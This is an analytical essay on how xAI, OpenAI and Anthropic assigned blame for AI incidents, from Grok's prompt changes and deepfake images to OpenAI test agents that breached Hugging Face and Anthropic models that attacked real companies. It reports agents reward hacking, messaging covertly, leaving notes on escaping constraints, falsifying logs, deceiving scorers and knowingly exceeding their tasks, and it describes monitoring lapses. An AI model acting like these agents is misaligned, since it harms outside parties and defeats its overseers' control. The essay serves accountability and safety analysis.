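xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and runs it on X, the social network that Musk also owns. In less than a year Grok caused three public scandals, and xAI or X blamed something different each time: an employee's unauthorised change, then faulty code and instructions, then the users. Like Amazon with Kiro, Musk's companies controlled both the model and the place where it did harm, so they could have investigated every part of the chain.

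### What a system prompt does

The first two explanations concern Grok's system prompt, which is text that a developer places before every conversation with a chatbot and that users normally don't see. When somebody tags Grok in a post on X, the model receives the system prompt and the posts in that thread, then writes a public reply. It is trained to give the system prompt particular weight.

The same instructions accompany every reply, so editing them changes the chatbot's behaviour across the whole network at once, without retraining. They are also open to interpretation. How a chatbot applies an instruction to be engaging depends on its training and on whether the thread is about football or Hitler, whereas ordinary software that hides posts older than a week applies the same rule to every post. The chatbot applies a single sentence from the developer millions of times, and nobody at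 the company has read most of the results.

### The unauthorised change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers 24 hours a day.

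xAI had blamed an employee before. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, attributed this to someone who had joined from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. That may be true, but he was also admitting that a recent recruit could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot used by millions of people. The employee plausibly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since the managers who made the prompt so easy to change got much less of the blame.

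Outsiders could check very little of the May explanation. One topic suddenly appeared in many unrelated threads, which fits a change to the prompt very well and would be hard to explain by user requests. But xAI did not name the person, give a motive or publish the altered text. Critics wondered whether the change was unauthorised, because Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, and xAI released nothing that would settle the question.

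The missing text would also show whether Grok did as instructed. If the new line was an instruction to raise South Africa in every reply, Grok followed it. If the line covered only what to say when somebody asked about South Africa, Grok applied it far more widely than its author intended, and calling the change "unauthorised" would explain where the instruction came from but not what Grok did with it.

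### The code and instructions of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and stopped the chatbot from replying in text. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. His explanation put part of the blame on users, some of whom had been baiting Grok.

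xAI gave a fuller account on 12 July. An update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Its engineers had removed and tested lines to see which ones caused the behaviour, and they identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, according to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. xAI apologised, removed the old code and said that it would publish the new prompt.

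This explanation was much better than the one in May, because it rested on experiments like those of Aditya and Gerson. However, xAI did not publish the results or the threads it used, so outsiders could not repeat the work. xAI had published Grok's prompts after the May incident, so people could see that on 6 July it had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many of them took this line to be the cause. By xAI's account, the lines responsible were in old code that the published prompt did not show, so outsiders would have needed to see all the text that Grok received to find them.

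xAI also said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", which goes further than its evidence. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They explain why Grok became ruder and more inclined to agree with the people around it, but a model with different training might have become ruder without praising Hitler. The obvious test would be to give the same three lines and the same threads to several companies' models. If they all behaved as Grok did, the instructions would deserve nearly all of the blame. If most did not, something in Grok's training contributed, and deleting the lines would have left it there.

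### The users of early 2026

The third episode began around 29 December 2025, when Musk announced that users could now have Grok edit images posted on X, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026*. People uploaded or found photographs of real women and children and asked Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

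X put the responsibility on the people making the requests. At the start of January it warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The companies also limited image generation to paying users around 9 January, and announced on 14 January that the Grok account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Two days later the *Guardian* reported that Grok could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X.

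Outsiders could check X's explanation more easily than xAI's earlier ones, because many of the requests were public posts that tagged Grok. Users clearly asked for these images. This was misuse by Shah and colleagues' definition, if the companies' terms, which forbade such content, reflected what the companies wanted.

However, the requests do not explain why Grok granted them. GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude with an elaborate cover story, but the requests described in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) took only a picture and a few words. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users stated that the people in them had not consented. Deception cannot explain those cases. Either Grok did not treat missing consent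 as a reason to refuse, or it did and complied anyway, which would be a more worrying kind of harmful compliance. xAI has published nothing that shows which is true.

### How courts and regulators answered

A judge in Amsterdam rejected the companies' argument that users were responsible. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had asked for an emergency order against xAI and two X companies. The defendants said they shared Offlimits' aims, but that the user made the image and "uses Grok as a tool". According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

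The judge replied that xAI was the right party to prevent unlawful images because it controlled what Grok could do. The judge left open whether xAI was liable for the images, since an order to stop them did not require a finding of liability. A court can therefore hold a person responsible for a request and still order the company to refuse it.

The facts also counted against the defendants. On 9 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, with no check on whether he had consented. The defendants replied that they had repeated the foundation's prompts and that the version of Grok built into X had refused them. They had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because such prompts are prohibited. The judge also noted that the defendants said such images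 were impossible while arguing that no technical measure could guarantee 100% compliance. The order of 26 March 2026 forbids xAI to digitally undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, or to produce child sexual abuse images there. Each of the three companies faces penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if it does not comply.

British law has been harder to apply to Grok's developer, xAI. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten, explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI image that a user shares as user-generated content, just as if a person had drawn it. Ofcom can therefore examine whether X protected people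 from illegal images, but it has less reason under the Act to examine why Grok made them. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on handling complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no provisional finding against X on the remaining duties and says a further update will follow before the end of the year.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, is suing Grok's developer, xAI, in the High Court in London over sexualised images of her. Asato wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). In *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the case as a test of whether a developer is liable for images that its users generate.

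The European Commission has been investigating X since 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

In the United States, the company's liability for the images depends largely on whose content they are, because a federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that a suit by three teenagers from Tennessee could test how far that protection extends. An image may be the user's content if Grok is a tool like a paintbrush, but the company has much less protection if Grok is the author. Another plaintiff, the writer Ashley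 St. Clair, alleges that Grok is a defective product, the same approach the families took in the chatbot death cases.

A proposed class action in California is also going ahead. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that one plaintiff posted a fully clothed photograph of herself and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. xAI, which has called itself SpaceXAI since July, asked for a pause and a move to Texas, and the judge refused both, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides who is responsible. A new Minnesota law does hold companies responsible, allowing fines of $500,000 per violation against those whose technology lets users create such images. xAI is challenging the law on free speech grounds, but a federal judge declined to suspend it in the meantime, according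 to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man who had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls the case one of the first of its kind. xAI says he engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). If so, he deserves a large share of the blame, more than OpenAI could fairly put on Adam Raine with its misuse defence. But his conduct is weak evidence about who was to blame in January, when users seem to have met few safeguards they had to defeat.

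### Bad management or unpredictable instructions

Vergnolle has no doubt that the company chose to remove safeguards or not to build them, and she argues that it did so because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed with the Commission assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

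This reading is persuasive for the images. The California plaintiffs say that people began asking Grok to undress women soon after it arrived on X in December 2024. xAI also marketed a "spicy" mode for its video generator. A company that then opens image editing to every user on a social network doesn't need to know anything about alignment to foresee what some of them will ask for. xAI may well be right that it cannot guarantee perfect compliance, since no developer can yet make a model refuse every harmful request. But that is a reason to withhold a feature until failures are rare, and it doesn't shift responsibility to users.

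From what is publicly known, the May episode was also mainly a failure of management. Someone gave Grok a political instruction, and the company's controls did not prevent this.

The July posts are harder to explain that way. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok relied too much on the mainstream media, and he wanted it to be less politically correct. xAI arguably asked for an offensive chatbot, but praising Hitler goes far beyond offending people who are politically correct, and nobody has shown that anyone at xAI wanted that. The posts embarrassed the company the day before it launched a new model, Grok 4. xAI's engineers had written the instructions and had access to the model, but they still needed experiments to find out which lines were responsible. The incident was an alignment failure in the looser sense, but it is not evidence of misalignment in the strict sense, because xAI published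 no reasoning showing that Grok knew its makers would object.

Better management would have limited the damage, since a few hours of testing on hostile threads might have exposed the problem before release. xAI needed such tests because reading the instructions was not enough to predict their effect, and an engineer who reviewed the three lines on 7 July could reasonably have approved them.

An even clearer example came within days, when users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said if they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI explained on 15 July that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, but that it should look up the views of xAI or Musk because xAI had built it. In this explanation, xAI did not blame an employee, faulty code or a malicious user. It changed the system prompt again to tell the model not to rely on the stated beliefs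 of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

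## OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, attributed to the models themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI also attributed an incident to its own models, this one much more serious than looking up Musk's opinions. Models it was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. No user had asked for this, and no attacker had hijacked the models. Amazon blamed an engineer's settings for what Kiro did, which left the agent's choice unexplained. OpenAI instead put its models' behaviour first, and critics accused it of hiding its staff's decisions.

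### An attacker that Hugging Face could not identify

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves it succeeded. Between 11 and 13 July, agents working on these tasks broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

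Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", which the company had studied through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, but supposed that "the attacker" was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

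Hugging Face had, in effect, assumed that this was misuse, with an agent doing the hacking for a person who wanted the data. That was a natural assumption after GTG-1002, and Hugging Face had little chance of learning otherwise from the traces on its own servers. The public still did not know whose agent it was when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on 20 July.

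OpenAI did not realise at first that it was involved. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

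### OpenAI's first account

In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified two models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The company had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and had gone there to get them.

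"Hyperfocused" suggests an employee who works too hard. It gives the models a motive but leaves open whether they recognised that they were doing something forbidden, which separates a mistake from misalignment. OpenAI's post named alignment as one of several things the company needed to strengthen, but its main lesson was that security and safety had to keep pace with models' capabilities.

Parts of this account were accurate but flattering. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but this happened six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the hack went on for days without the company noticing. The post also left out any communication between agents. The public first heard of that from unnamed sources,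 who told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

On 28 July OpenAI revised its description of the second model, saying that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. It also said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to break into Hugging Face. The correction may well be accurate, but it also suited the company. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for a quick rollout of its latest model.

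### Rogue models in the headlines

The first headlines mostly made the models the actors, but they differed in how much of OpenAI's account they adopted. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), from 21 July, attributed the claim to OpenAI. A day later, Fortune's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stated it as fact, and a second Fortune article (2026) called the incident a warning shot. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, from 23 July, was more sceptical, since "blamed" implies that OpenAI chose where to put the responsibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had run much the same text on 22 July, including a section on experts who thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology.

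Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes a science news site's headline of 25 July, "No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face". Haggstrom himself considers the incident the clearest warning shot so far. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on 7 August objected that words like "rogue" and "escape" make faulty software sound human.

Part of the disagreement over the headlines came from the two meanings of "rogue". The word can describe anyone who acts without orders, even a soldier who leaves his post only to look for food, or it can mean a villain with plans of his own. Defenders of the headlines usually had the first meaning in mind, while critics usually had the second.

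Coverage of this incident raised alignment at once, unlike coverage of the espionage campaign. Fortune explained in the first week that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, is a type of misalignment. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, told the magazine that safety researchers had been warning about misalignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said that the incident should make people take loss of control seriously, because nobody had intended it, no human was involved and it had done real harm. In a Common Dreams article, the policy specialist Peter Wildeford said that "the AI itself was the attacker", rather than a malevolent person using AI.

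### The case against blaming the models

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing the AI as acting on its own made OpenAI look less responsible. He pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In his view, the system had not gone rogue, because it had followed its prompt.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, went further. She called it "a convenient framing" to give the models an autonomy or intent that they don't have. She said it let OpenAI escape responsibility and made its models look unstoppable, when the company had neglected basic engineering that could have prevented the incident entirely. She was still making this argument in September, after the detailed reports had come out, in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots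 Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026).

The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most technical version of this argument. ExploitGym exists to test whether models can break into systems, so in Newport's view a model that broke into one had revealed no devious new capability. A language model proposes steps and a control program carries them out. Researchers know that the proposals can be strange, and the ExploitGym paper had reported that agents often used a different flaw from the one they had been given. Newport argued that OpenAI's mistake was to let such a system run without enough care. He cited Financial Times reporting that the company had adopted "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic, that it had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident", and that some of its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

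The security firm Bitdefender also wrote that the AIs were not at fault and that OpenAI should answer for failing to isolate its test. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a critic who summed up OpenAI's message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model."

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick found three competing accounts of how the incident had happened. Admirers of AI thought it happened because OpenAI's models were so good. One of them, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done it all autonomously. People worried about existential risk agreed that the models were that good and found this alarming. Many security specialists thought instead that OpenAI had been bad at its job. Dan Guido, for example, described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

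Klonick mostly agreed with the security specialists. She argued that OpenAI had turned an apology into an advertisement for a product so capable that it hacked a real company by accident. OpenAI had even brought its victim into a programme that gives defenders access to its models. She feared that this version of events would lead politicians to regulate an overpowering machine instead of a careless firm, and pointed to the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress had introduced the day after the announcement.

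Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, responded to a cruder form of this argument in *A big week for AI denialism*. People had told him that the attack was a marketing stunt or that software cannot be said to intend anything. He granted that attributing values and intentions to models risks excusing the people who built them. But he wrote that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the incident showed both the responsibility and the lack of full control. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

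Nearly everyone in this argument relied on two short company posts and some press reports. The evidence that could test their claims came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published a summary and a technical report, and two outside organisations published their own report.

### OpenAI's second account

The August summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. OpenAI now named four patterns of misalignment that had contributed:

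- reward hacking
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
- agents adopting goals from one another

For the first of these, OpenAI examined the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, briefly considered whether this was allowed, then copied it and received a high reward. Training then made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the computing environment became more frequent during one of the model's training runs.

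Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the longer the company let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

The unauthorised communication probably came from training too. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the research model extended this habit to situations where it was meant to work alone. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

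An exchange between agents illustrates the fourth pattern. One agent sought to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

This is a much better explanation than "hyperfocused" because it includes the source of the behaviour and measurements of it. By OpenAI's own account, training had rewarded tendencies that the company did not want, which makes the incident an alignment failure in the looser sense. However, OpenAI took the measurements itself, after improving its monitoring software with hindsight.

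OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but its technical report, published the same day, called it "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Calling it an outlier weakens the warning. The combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and thousands of agents sharing one service may be rare, but the habits OpenAI found had appeared in ordinary training tasks about spreadsheets and software months before anyone combined them with a hacking test.

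### What the agents knew

OpenAI had also let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings on what the agents did and wrote.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. They turned it into an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

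The incident began on 8 July, when an agent asked other agents for ideas after correctly concluding that its task could not be completed in the intended way. Within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring software checked nothing else. But some agents had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for what they called the "collective".

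*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by a Redwood researcher, describes the attack as an offshoot of this effort. METR found that most of the models already had the answer, or a way to get it, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In July, OpenAI had said they were after the test solutions, and a Georgetown researcher had compared them for NPR to a student breaking into the teacher's house for the answer key. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, roughly 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and roughly 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check this classification carefully.

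In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander asked whether the agents knew they were doing wrong, and noted that OpenAI had not released the information that would answer this. METR later quoted the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond what it was meant to do, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

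This knowledge rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

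The agents were also willing to deceive, though mostly to fool the automated scorer rather than people. At least a fifth of them wrote about tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, such as when one agent gave malicious code an innocent-sounding description.

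On this evidence, many of the agents meet the strict definition of misalignment, because they knew they were exceeding their task. The evidence is much stronger than for Kiro or the Replit agent, because over a thousand transcripts record reasoning written before the action, rather than a confession afterwards. The case is weaker for agents like the one that waited for a "GO", because an OpenAI researcher suggested that agents trained to collaborate might treat messages from their peers as instructions. An agent that sincerely believed another agent could authorise the attack was making a mistake, although that belief conveniently allowed it to go ahead.

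### What the investigators could not examine

METR describes the limits of its work at length. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the first message boards in May and most of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research network, which continued until 19 July and ended with agents in full control of one of its computing clusters.

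The investigators had agreed to answer seven questions about matters such as which models took part, what they were told, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. They could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The only explanation of why the models behaved this way still comes from OpenAI.

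OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

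The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case the analysis did not say explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. Any resulting bias would probably make the models look better than they were.

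The most serious gap in the evidence about motive is that METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away after the incident. METR had called for such access in July, and without it nobody outside OpenAI could do the resampling that might separate the causes. An investigator could restart an agent just before it joined the attack, remove the messages from its peers and see whether it still went ahead. If it stopped, the group's influence would explain a lot; otherwise, the habit of cheating would be the larger problem. The investigator could also add a plain statement that no other agent could grant permission, to test whether the agents that waited for a "GO" were really confused.

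### Safeguards, warnings and orders

The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI chose not to monitor these tests with software it already had, which reads models' chains of thought and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Switching off the classifiers that block hacking was defensible, since the company could not measure how well a model hacks while stopping it from hacking. But monitoring the agents would not have lowered their scores, so Khlaaf is right that the company neglected something fairly basic.

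Klonick wrote that the models got out because "someone left the door open", which is partly true. In a misconfiguration, OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for a shared service, and the agents built the first message board in May with those credentials alone. A better isolated test would have had no shared service to attack. But to reach the internet and Hugging Face in July, the agents found and used previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested.

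These are all enabling conditions, which explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face and why nobody stopped them. Even the missing safeguards explain less about the agents' choice than Cools suggested because, as METR understands it, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, one trained to comply with any request.

OpenAI also reported that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt. This supports the critics, because a choice by OpenAI's staff made a very large difference. It also reflects badly on the model, which apparently does not reliably stay within bounds unless it is told to.

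The warning signs count heavily against OpenAI. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Investigators found that agents had taken control of it. The investigators closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the warning signs in its headline on 26 August, a very different emphasis from the "rogue" headlines of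 July.

After these warnings, the company can hardly call the July attack unforeseeable. But the warnings are also evidence about the models. In May and June, staff saw agents doing things nobody had asked for, and in July the agents rebuilt their message board within days of the company's first countermeasures. Newport cites experts' expectation of such behaviour as a reason not to call it rogue. But whether a model ignored its limits doesn't depend on whether anyone expected it to, though a company that did expect it is more negligent if it leaves the model unsupervised.

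Nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, but METR reports that the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw against one target, and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule constantly and put enormous effort into getting round it. Cools's claim that the system had followed its prompt was reasonable in July, when the instructions were not public, but the transcripts contradict it.

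Khlaaf's objection to the word "intent" is harder to settle, but it matters little because one can describe everything in METR's report without that word. Agents often wrote that an action was outside their task and then took it. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay written after the report came out, still rejects the language of rogue AI. That may be sensible, since the agents seem to have had no purpose beyond the test and the message board that grew up around it. But some wrote that they had drifted from their own tasks into working for the "swarm", which comes closer to a goal of their own than anything in the database cases.

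The incident was also a limited loss of control. The agents acted outside OpenAI's direction, and the company did not notice until eight days after the intrusion began. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models did not copy themselves anywhere. They kept running on OpenAI's computers, where staff could shut them down once they noticed the intrusion. OpenAI was more cautious and wrote only of "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

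Klonick's charge that OpenAI was advertising fits its July post quite well, since the post described state-of-the-art abilities and invited defenders to apply for access to them. The charge fits OpenAI's conduct in August poorly. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, was still holding back its largest planned training run, and had written that the incident "should never have occurred". It had also admitted most of the failings its critics had guessed at. If the company had hoped to blame its models, it had largely given up.

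Newton's position fits the evidence best. OpenAI trained the models, rewarded their cheating without noticing, gave them impossible tasks, left them unwatched and dismissed an alert. The models then did something they had described as out of bounds. Calling this misalignment doesn't excuse OpenAI, because it came from training the company had designed.

Few of the critics pointed out that outsiders have seen much more evidence about the models than about OpenAI's decisions, which also supports their case. METR and Redwood could examine how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Outsiders have searched more than a thousand transcripts of the models' reasoning, mostly by delegating the work to AI agents. The public has only a few sentences from OpenAI about what its staff were thinking when they let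 the tests continue on 27 June.

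## Anthropic's test incidents, first attributed to misconfiguration and then to misalignment

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. It began searching on 23 July 2026, two days after the announcement, and found three cases the next day. When Anthropic published them on 30 July, it mainly blamed the set-up of the tests. By 9 September it had concluded that its models were misaligned. It had learned little more about what the models did in those cases, but it had run experiments on why they did it.

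### The July verdict

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests that went wrong. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, and neither company knew.

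After failing to find the data, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered a real company online with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package for its fictional target to install on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real.

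Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. The models' instructions contained a false statement, and because these tests normally use realistic targets, a real-looking website did not prove the instructions wrong. The models had been assigned to attack somebody else's system, and none had pursued a goal of its own. Claude had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to get out of their environment. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

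Some facts in the same post fitted badly with the explanation that the models had made a mistake. Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It later tried to get money for a phone number it needed to register an account. Anthropic wrote that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer a test, and that the model's behaviour was less than ideal, but still accepted that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation.

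### A fourth incident and a new verdict

Anthropic had partly changed its position by 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues, but the company did not yet know whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirmed both alignment issues: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

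Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, when staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a batch that the July search had missed. In one transcript, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside party's machine, took credentials and read one person's personal information.

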